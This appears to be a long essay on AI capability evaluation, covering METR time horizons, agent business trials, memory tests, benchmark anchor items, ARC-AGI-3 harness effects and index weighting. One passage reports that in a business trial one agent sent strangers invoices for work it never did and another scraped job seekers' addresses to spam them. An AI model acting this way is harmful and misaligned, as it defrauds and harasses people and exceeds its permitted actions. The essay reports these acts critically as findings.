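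METR replaced these measurements in November 2026 with a broader set. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

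This affects how far results from the original suite generalise. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, which also makes them the kind of task developers can most easily train models on by rewarding success. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

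OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with the METR horizons expected from the models' scores on a broad index of capability. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are a good reason not to read a horizon on clean software tasks as a forecast for research projects. Naam's conclusion that the charts are wrong goes too far, because his figures combine an extrapolation with a change of task, and a difference of 30 or 40 times is within the range that METR itself expects between kinds of work.

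Extrapolating to months or years is even harder. METR points out that its suite doesn't come from a precisely defined population of tasks, so different reasonable choices of tasks would produce different trends. All the tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year task that one person could do without consulting anyone is unusual, and a system that could do it might still be unable to run a department.

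### Agents that run for days

Evaluators can also let an agent work for days and observe the results. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, run by the AI safety start-up Andon Labs, AI agents thought up and ran 15 real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, email, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something that customers could not get from a chatbot.

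The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. The table combines Andon Labs' results for the individual businesses.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Profit is a sensible measure of a business over several years, but over three days it mostly measures how little an agent spends. A ranking by number of sales would have put Claude far ahead.

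The results also vary too much to show whether Claude or Gemini did better. One of Claude's businesses, which printed programmes for funerals, lost $503, half of Claude's total loss. Without it, Claude's average loss would have been about $128. Five businesses per model are too few to tell whether this was a typical mistake or bad luck. The test also had no human contestants, and plenty of sound businesses run by people would show a loss after three days.

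A similar trial produced much worse behaviour. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a forum and sent them spam. Finding such behaviour is probably the best reason to run long trials, since short tests with a fixed answer give a system little opportunity for it. Andon Labs' trial may have been tamer because of its rule against contacting strangers, although the models were also different.

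The length of these runs is weak evidence of how long a task the agents can handle. Almost all of Bottleneck Labs' agents spent most of their time paused, and one, Muse, stayed idle for more than 40 of the 72 hours. A useful report of a long run would include the working time, the number of actions and when things went wrong, as well as the total elapsed time. An agent that makes a fatal decision in the first hour may end with the same loss as one that runs a business well for three days and then loses track of its stock, but only the second agent's failure is related to the length of the task.

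Real trials are also impossible to repeat exactly. Customers, prices and competitors change, so next year's model will be tested in a different market. A simulation can present every model with the same customers, but it leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of.

### Teaching something and checking it later

Andon Labs has also had an agent based on Google's Gemini running a café in Stockholm since April 2026, while people cook and serve. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. The agent arranged electricity, permits and supplier accounts. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

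Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When the record of an old order no longer fits, the agent can't access it. This could well explain repeated orders, but not the tomatoes, which were a mistake the first time. Evaluators can't tell from a real café how much of the waste came from forgetting and how much from poor judgement, so they need a test in which they control what there is to remember.

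To test retention across sessions, the evaluator first checks that the system doesn't already know the material, which should be invented because the system may have seen any real fact in training. The evaluator then teaches the material in one session and tests the system immediately. Without this immediate test, an evaluator could mistake a failure to learn for a failure to retain. After some unrelated work, the evaluator tests the system again in a new session. If the success rate is 10% before teaching, 90% immediately afterwards and 60% in the later session, the system has kept 50 of the 80 percentage points it gained, or about 63%.

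What the evaluator teaches makes a difference to how one has to test it:

- A fact might be that a warehouse closes at three on Fridays. A direct question about closing times tests recall. Asking the system to schedule a Friday delivery is better, because it has to notice that the fact matters.
- With a preference, a direct question gives too much away. If a user has said that she prefers trains to planes, the later session should ask for a travel plan and not mention trains. A copy of the system that never heard the preference should get the same request, in case it would have suggested the train anyway.
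- A procedure, such as a company's rules for handling complaints, calls for new cases. The system can't pass by repeating what it read, and a partial success can show which step it lost.

The test should also change some of the facts it has given the system. If a warehouse starts closing at five, for example, a system that has stored both the old and new closing times may answer with either. A test that only adds facts will not reveal this fault.

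GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, even though models are excellent at using information in their context. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tested what they classify as working memory by asking Gemini models to recognise, reverse or sort sequences of up to 1,600 characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every item right, but the comparison with people is strained. In the usual human version, people have to remember digits that an examiner reads aloud once, whereas the model's sequence stays in the prompt while it works, so it doesn't have to remember anything.

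Continual learning is the harder case, in which a system acquires one skill after another and has to keep the earlier ones. A standard measure is backward transfer:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of skills, and $R_{j,i}$ is the success rate on skill $i$ just after the system has learned skill $j$. Suppose a system learns three kinds of accounting. It scores 90% on the first kind right after learning it and 60% after learning all three, and its score on the second falls from 85% to 80%. Backward transfer is then the average of −30 and −5, or −17.5 points. A positive value would mean later learning had improved the earlier skills.

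A system that learns nothing can't forget anything, so its backward transfer is zero, which looks better than −17.5. Evaluators should therefore also report final success rates. They should also test whether earlier learning helps the system learn the next skill faster, which is one of the things Bieger and colleagues wanted from a test of general systems.

### Does a notes file count as memory?

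A system can pass many retention tests without any change to the model. If the earlier sessions fit into the context window, the software around the model can paste them in before the new question. The agent can also save a note such as "prefers trains" in a file and read it at the start of each session, but it loses that information if someone deletes the file.

For someone choosing an assistant, retention that relies on saved notes should count. A doctor who reads a patient's notes before an appointment can avoid prescribing a drug that caused an allergic reaction last year, and that is what matters to the patient.

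Relying on saved notes is weaker evidence that a system can learn. Reading notes works well for facts and preferences, which fit in a sentence, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as swimming. Rereading also requires repeated processing that learning avoids. A system that goes through a million words of history before each of 1,000 questions reads a billion words, which is unimpressive by Chollet's standard of efficiency.

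The practical solution is to design tests in which these methods start to fail and see how the system copes. One way is to teach more material than the context window holds. Another is to give no hint during the lesson about what will matter later, so that an agent that takes notes has to judge what to write down. Some questions should draw on many sessions. For example, no single note may answer "Which of my suppliers have been late more than twice?", so an agent that recorded each delivery separately would have to find all the records and count the late deliveries for each supplier.

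An evaluator can then delete the notes and repeat all the questions. The difference between the two scores is the contribution of the notes, and any remaining gain over the score before teaching is retained in the model itself. Publishing both scores lets readers decide what to call memory. The evaluator also has to report exactly what carried over between sessions, since a chatbot may automatically bring material from earlier conversations into a new one, while the same model reached through an API usually starts without it.

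### One battery, several generations of models

Evaluators can also give the same tests to a series of models and look for a trend, instead of following one system through time. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used clinical test. They gave these to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. They had to leave out tasks that require drawing or handling objects, including every task in the processing speed index.

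On the Wechsler scale, the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The models scored between 139 and 150 for working memory and between 114 and 145 for verbal comprehension. For perceptual reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and the others between 50 and 58. Averaging the three scores would have put several of these models fairly close to the human average and hidden a profile that no ordinary person has.

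This battery was nearly useless for measuring further progress, because three of the six models already had the top score of 150 in working memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built their own, the AIQ Benchmark, which is unrelated to Pereyda and Holder's measure of the same name. It has 428 items in nine subtests, modelled on Wechsler's but with a much wider range of difficulty. They gave it to six Gemini models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the subtests.

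| Subtest | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Reversing a number sequence | 39 | 56 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 36 | 53 | 62 | 84 | 80 |
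| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53 | 55 | 53 | 63 | 69 | 80 |

Each algebra puzzle describes a set of balanced scales, and the solver has to work out which shapes would balance another scale. The verbal and picture versions use the same mathematics, so a gap in performance between them should come from difficulty reading the picture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that the models mastered the verbal version much sooner, and they take this "sharp dissociation" as a sign of a basic limitation in how the models work.

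Their own results undermine this interpretation. The gap was 33 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21 for 2.5 Pro, but the newest model got 97.4% on both versions. If the difficulty with pictures were built into the architecture, it should have lasted more than a few releases. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also describe visual-perceptual organisation as largely stagnant. That was true of the subtest on spotting what is missing until Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scores then rose from 53% to 80% over the next three models. "Slower" would be a fairer description, though this is still one of the two weakest subtests and, with 49 items, its margin of error is wide.

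The six models also cover only three generations. The columns alternate between Flash, Google's smaller and cheaper line, and Pro, its larger one. Progress is easier to see by comparing each model with the previous one of the same size. For pattern completion, the Flash models went from 29% to 53% to 84% and the Pro models from 36% to 62% to 80%. The apparent drop at the end of that row comes from comparing a Flash model with a Pro model, and it amounts to two questions out of 45.

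Galatzer-Levy and colleagues summarise the overall progress as a more than 50-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Odds exaggerate progress near the top of a scale. If the old model got a question right half the time, 52 times the odds means a success rate of 98%, which is less than double the old rate.

These subtests are saturated too. The last two models scored 100% on all four working-memory subtests, but each subtest has only 18 items, and a model that was right 85% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept that the current version probably can't detect improvements in future models. They recommend replacing the items periodically and measuring each new set against a reference model, as they did with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

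### Anchor items and how they wear out

Replacing the items makes scores harder to compare across versions. If last year's best model scored 60% on the old version and this year's scores 60% on the new one, the models may be equal, or this year's model may be much better and the questions much harder. Test designers deal with this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, unchanged from one version to the next so that they can link the two scales.

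Suppose three anchor items had difficulties of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 on last year's scale, where 0 was the average ability of last year's models. This year, the evaluator calibrates the test on new models and sets their average ability to 0. The same items now have difficulties of −0.8, −0.2 and 0.4. Each difficulty has dropped by 1, and since the questions haven't changed, the new models' average ability must be 1 higher. Adding 1 to every new ability estimate puts it on the old scale.

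Suppose that the third question has leaked and the new models have memorised the answer. Its difficulty comes out at −1.1 instead of 0.4, so it seems to have become easier by 2.5. The average shift over the three anchors rises from 1 to 1.5, and the evaluator overestimates every new model's progress by half a unit, including on questions that nobody has seen. A leaked anchor therefore distorts the results more than an ordinary leaked question, which raises only the score on that question.

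An evaluator can catch a single leak because the leaked item shifts much more than the others, and can remove its effect by using the median shift, which is still 1. But if most of the anchors leak together, they shift by similar amounts, and the result looks like real progress.

Anchors are especially likely to leak because they stay in use. Every new model has to answer them, often on its developer's servers, and a question with a 5% chance of leaking in each round has only a 60% chance of staying secret through ten rounds. Anchors can also leak through publication. The AIQ Benchmark paper prints sample questions with the correct answers marked, which is normal practice and helps readers judge the test, but those questions can no longer serve as anchors. The Wechsler edition in the study dates from 2008, so its ideas and probably some of its content have had many years to reach the web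 pages that companies train their models on.

Evaluators can replace a few anchors in each version and keep the rest, so that no question stays in use for long, but errors accumulate across versions. If each link between neighbouring versions has an independent error of 0.1, a comparison across nine links has an error of about 0.3. Software can also generate new questions from the same template, as in much of the AIQ Benchmark. This prevents a model from memorising answers, but developers can generate practice questions from a similar template, and small changes in wording may alter the difficulty.

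Another way to link the versions is to give the new questions to old models. This takes extra work and is possible only while the companies that run the old models keep them available. METR re-tested only some older models, including GPT-4, on its enlarged suite in January 2026. The rest kept their earlier estimates, so the long-run trend still combines results from two different sets of tasks.

METR has an advantage here because human completion time can partly serve as an anchor. A new task that takes people four hours can be placed on the scale even if no earlier model has attempted it, and METR can retire a leaked task without losing the scale. But this works only if someone measures the human time and if a four-hour task in the new suite is about as hard for AI systems as one in the old suite. Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows how the relationship between human time and difficulty for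 AI systems can break down even among short tasks, and most of the longest tasks had no measured human time.

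## How software, memory and budget around a model change its score

An agent may pass a retention test only because the software around it saved notes. That software, the harness, also affects tests unrelated to long-term memory. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. When it chooses a move in a game, it can use only what it learned in training and what the harness sends it.

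In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, a harness typically goes through these steps on each turn:

1. Convert the current grid into text.
2. Add material from earlier turns, such as past grids and moves, the model's notes or its earlier reasoning.
3. If the text is now too long, delete or condense part of it.
4. Send the text to the model, which may use any tools the harness provides before it picks an action.
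5. Carry out the action and record the result.

These choices can change the score a lot, even though the model and the game stay the same. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the held-out games in September 2026, the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the model gets to remember

Leading models usually reason privately before they answer. Suppose a model works out over several paragraphs that yellow tiles rotate the key, then presses "up". If the harness keeps only the move, the model has to work out what yellow tiles do again on the next turn.

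OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

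OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarizes the older part of the conversation. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Because OpenAI's figures are for both changes together, they don't show which one helped more. Sol still scored below the average human tester, who OpenAI estimates would have scored 48%.

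A poor score with one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of the game dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching among five contradictory theories. The switching may reflect muddled thinking, but the harness could also have contributed. If it deleted old grids as it did for Sol, the model would have lost much of the evidence against a theory by the time it returned to that theory.

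Compaction can lose important details too. Another option is to keep the complete record outside the context window and let the model look things up there. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 competition's paper track with a method that lets a model search its full history with code.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

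| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider adapter: score | Provider adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 percentage points. With the adapter, effort made no clear difference, since the best and worst scores in the table differ by the equivalent of less than one game out of 55. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). More reasoning seems to partly compensate for poor memory, perhaps because it helps the model recover conclusions that the harness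 discarded.

With the standard harness, running Astra at medium effort cost 84% more than at maximum effort and produced a much lower score, even though medium effort uses less reasoning per move. ARC Prize explains that Astra finished games in fewer actions at higher effort, so it needed fewer requests overall.

The adapter also saved computation. Constantin reports that in the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and were about 3.66 times as fast. These cases leave out every game that Astra could solve only with the adapter, so the figures don't measure the saving across the whole test.

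Constantin's title is overstated, however. ARC Prize says the adapter gave Astra no hints about the games and only let it reuse its own earlier thinking, so Astra still had to work out the rules and goals itself.

News reports, including one by Constantin's outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the held-out games. Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. About 55 points of the apparent 92-point improvement remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 came from switching to the adapter.

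### Two harnesses, two rankings

The gap between harnesses also varies from model to model. The standard-harness scores in this table are from Faisal's account of the results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December 2026. The higher scores are from ARC Prize's own results table.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results table | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% | 16.5 |
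| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for each score. Faisal attributes the OpenAI and Google scores to provider adapters. Anthropic's score presumably came from one too, since it is far above the model's standard result.

OpenAI's model is first in one column and Anthropic's in the other. The adapter scores are all near the maximum and barely separate the three models, while the standard scores are more than 30 points apart. The standard harness therefore still separates leading models, but the difference is harder to interpret. Claude may be better at learning games, or it may be better at writing notes it can use later. Both abilities are valuable, but ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure only the first.

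### Harnesses from outside groups

Outside groups have added tools to the harness. Zeng and colleagues compared three harnesses on the 25 public games. The official basic harness had no tools. The coding harness (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's) let the model keep notes in files and run programs. The third, Schema, had the model write its theory of the game as a program. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% with the basic harness and rose sharply with the other two.

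| Model and effort | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 62.3% | 96.7% |

Here, too, the ranking depends on the harness. At maximum effort, Sol scored higher than Fable 5 with the coding harness but lower with Schema.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered, testing Opus 4.8 on the ten public games whose human baselines had the most actions. The full version scored 72.9%. When the agent described the rules in prose instead of code, its score fell to 58.8%. On one level, where the player has to fit pieces together, the prose version needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the code version. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from removing the check that stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails.

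The public games are easier than the held-out ones, and anyone building a harness can study them beforehand. ARC Prize tested Astra on held-out games, whereas Zeng and colleagues ran their own tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts results like theirs if the method is general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize checks them only in exceptional cases.

Schema's first published score also combined two models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that Opus 4.8 played every game, then Fable 5 replayed those with scores below 80, and the higher score counted. The total was 98.98%. Keeping the better of two attempts can raise a score even if the second model is no better than the first. If two independent attempts each have a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. The high score didn't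 depend on this rule, because Fable 5 later scored 99.2% alone.

NVIDIA's harness, AVO, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. Strands Agents' harness scored 99.95% with the same model and fairly ordinary tools. It saved each board to a file and let the model search the log and run scripts. Its developers published their code, so others can check the result.

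SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model...* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch story, contrasts AVO's 100% with about 30% for Opus 5 without the harness. This comparison exaggerates the harness's effect, because AVO played the public games, while the lower figure is an official score on held-out games (30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The held-out games can be much harder. In ARC Prize's own testing, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the held-out ones. ARC Prize was also short of time and tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, so the model might have done better at maximum effort.

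Results from the 2026 competition are better evidence that a good harness helps with games its designers haven't seen. Entrants had to run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a compressed version of an open-source Qwen model and scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

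These scores are higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, although the competition uses a different set of games. The harness only partly explains them. Frieder also tried model weights trained by reinforcement learning, and concluded that many design and training choices together produced the result.

### The same harness for everyone?

According to OpenAI's summary, ARC Prize argues that a simple, common harness exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. If two models get the same information and tools, any difference in their scores must come from the models or from chance. Companies also can't raise their scores by hiring better harness engineers.

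But testing every model with the same harness can still favour some of them. OpenAI trains its models to reason with their earlier thoughts available, which is also how they work in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes those thoughts probably lowers their scores more than it lowers the score of a model that has learned to take careful notes.

OpenAI therefore recommends testing with the settings that its products use. This is sensible for anyone deciding whether to buy the product, because customers don't use a model in ARC Prize's harness. It is less useful for comparing models, because companies would use different settings and could present a trick for one benchmark as a normal setting.

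According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chollet has proposed a compromise. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that all of a company's API customers can use. He admits that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considers it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

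His rule clearly permits retained reasoning and compaction, but Schema is a harder case. It helps with more than coloured grids. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on the text-based games of DiG-bench, it raised Astra's wins from 11 to 19 of the 21 public games at medium effort and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. But its designers built it specifically for discovering the rules of unfamiliar environments, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 tests, so it is more specialised than a setting that helps with any long conversation.

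Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour testing whole systems, partly because outsiders often can't separate a system's parts. For example, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that Astra's adapter passes back to the model.

But tools can change what a test measures. Web search does this for history questions, and Schema has a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3. The model still has to discover the rules and choose the target, but ready-made search software can find the route. Planning is one of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, so a score with Schema is weaker evidence of the model's own planning. It is still good evidence of what the model and the software can do together.

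Burnell and colleagues also want people and AI systems to have the same tools, which is a reason to prefer the adapter when comparing a model with people. The people who set ARC-AGI-3's baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness takes some of that memory away from a model, while Schema adds search software that the people didn't have. The adapter, by ARC Prize's definition, adds only memory. The standard score is still useful for comparing models with each other, if readers know that it partly reflects note-taking.

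### What to report with a score

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games in a September 2026 run by ARC Prize, at high reasoning effort, with a provider adapter that retained reasoning and compacted long conversations, at a cost of $18,817. That sentence is enough for a useful report of Astra's best result. ARC Prize's results table gives only a date, a company, a model name and a score, and its single row for GPT-6.2 covers both Astra and Sol.

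For a reader to interpret or repeat a result, the evaluator should state:

- the exact model, its effort setting and the date of the test
- which items the system attempted, whether they were public, and who ran the test
- what the harness carried forward, how it shortened long records, and whether anyone designed or adjusted it for this benchmark
- which tools the system could use, and whether the people in the human baseline had them
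- how many attempts the system had, how much its score varied between them, and whether the evaluator averaged them or kept the best
- the total cost in money, tokens and time
- any limits on actions, time or spending, and how unfinished tasks affected the score

Token counts and running time are worth reporting because prices change. If a company halves its prices, the same run costs half as much even though the system is no more efficient. The competition avoids this problem by giving every entry the same hardware and a fixed number of hours, but this works only for models that entrants can run themselves.

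Spending limits can also make a system look less capable than it is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks any remaining tasks as incorrect when a model can't produce a full set of results. Suppose a system solves the first 30 of 55 games perfectly and then runs out of budget. It would score 55%, the same as a system that attempted all 55 and failed 25.

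## Averaging scores from different abilities

Even a fully documented score covers only one benchmark. To say which system is better overall, an evaluator has to combine several scores, usually by averaging them. The average depends on the evaluator's choices about how much each test counts, how to put different kinds of score on one scale, and how far a high score on one ability may offset a low score on another (compensability).

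### Weights that nobody chose

Suppose system X scores 90 on mathematics and 10 on memory, while system Y scores 60 on both. If the average includes one test of each ability, Y leads by 60 to 50. If it includes five mathematics tests and one memory test, X leads by 77 to 60. X comes first whenever mathematics has more than 62.5% of the weight. Mathematics can get that much weight by accident, because its questions are easy to write and mark, while a proper memory test needs a delay before recall.

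An evaluator can average the five mathematics tests first and then give each ability equal weight. But the evaluator has to decide what counts as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged their two long-term memory domains into a single domain, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57% for the same performance.

Another approach is to choose weights for a purpose. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes separate indexes for different professions, weighted by how often each capability comes up in that profession's work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing domains by their share of the economy and prefer to track the areas where the best models will have the most impact. Their benchmark therefore includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate.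 This choice is reasonable for an investor but a poor guide to generality, since an ability can be part of general intelligence without being worth much money.

### The parts of one index

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one number. These are the weights in version 5, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Evaluation | What the system does | Weight |
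|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long business projects | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows in simulated business software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work through a command line | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research workflows | 15% |
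| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult academic questions | 10% |

Abilities left out of the average have a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis tests speech and languages other than English separately, so a model that can't hear doesn't get a lower score. Long-term memory doesn't count either. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, without the model's earlier work. A model could therefore rank first even if, like GPT-5, it couldn't store memories at all.

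The weight of a single question in the index varies widely. CritPt's hard subset has 40 questions, each worth a quarter of a point. AA-Omniscience has 3,000, and one more correct answer adds about 0.003 points for accuracy. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a margin equal to four CritPt questions.

Scaling also affects how much each score counts, in ways the table doesn't show. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing competitors in pairs, as in chess. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes about 66%. A lead of 200 Elo points adds 10 percentage points on this evaluation and 1.5 points in the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would increase the lead in the index to three points, although the official weight would still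 be 15%.

Removing easy questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can solve all the easy questions, the gap between them on the full set would be about six points instead of 11. The hard subset separates strong models better, but it gives physics 75% more influence on their ranking.

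Whether to give partial credit is another such choice. On AutomationBench-AA, a model earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for the whole task if it breaks a rule. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% by this method in September, but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the tasks.

Six models each lead at least one of the nine evaluations, so each would come first under some set of weights. The overall score can also hide large differences between abilities. In Sebastian Raschka's breakdown by category, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

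### A family of averages

An ordinary average allows full compensation: ten points lost on memory can always be made up by ten points gained on an equally weighted mathematics test. The generalised mean lets the evaluator vary this. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and equal weights, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls compensability, or how much high scores can make up for low ones. At $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower exponents give more influence to the lowest scores. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$, the result is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

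The table adds system Z, which scores 100 on mathematics and 40 on memory.

| Exponent | Average | X (90, 10) | Y (60, 60) | Z (100, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 60 | 63 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 60 | 57 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Z scores higher than Y on the first two averages and lower on the other two. An evaluator who reports that one of them is "more intelligent overall" is therefore making an assumption, even if unintentionally, about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

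The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean makes less difference when none of the scores is very low, and most of the disagreement is about scores close to zero. Mistral Large 4's four category scores are far apart, but their geometric mean is 23.7, only about two points below the arithmetic mean.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging over a range of them:

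$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

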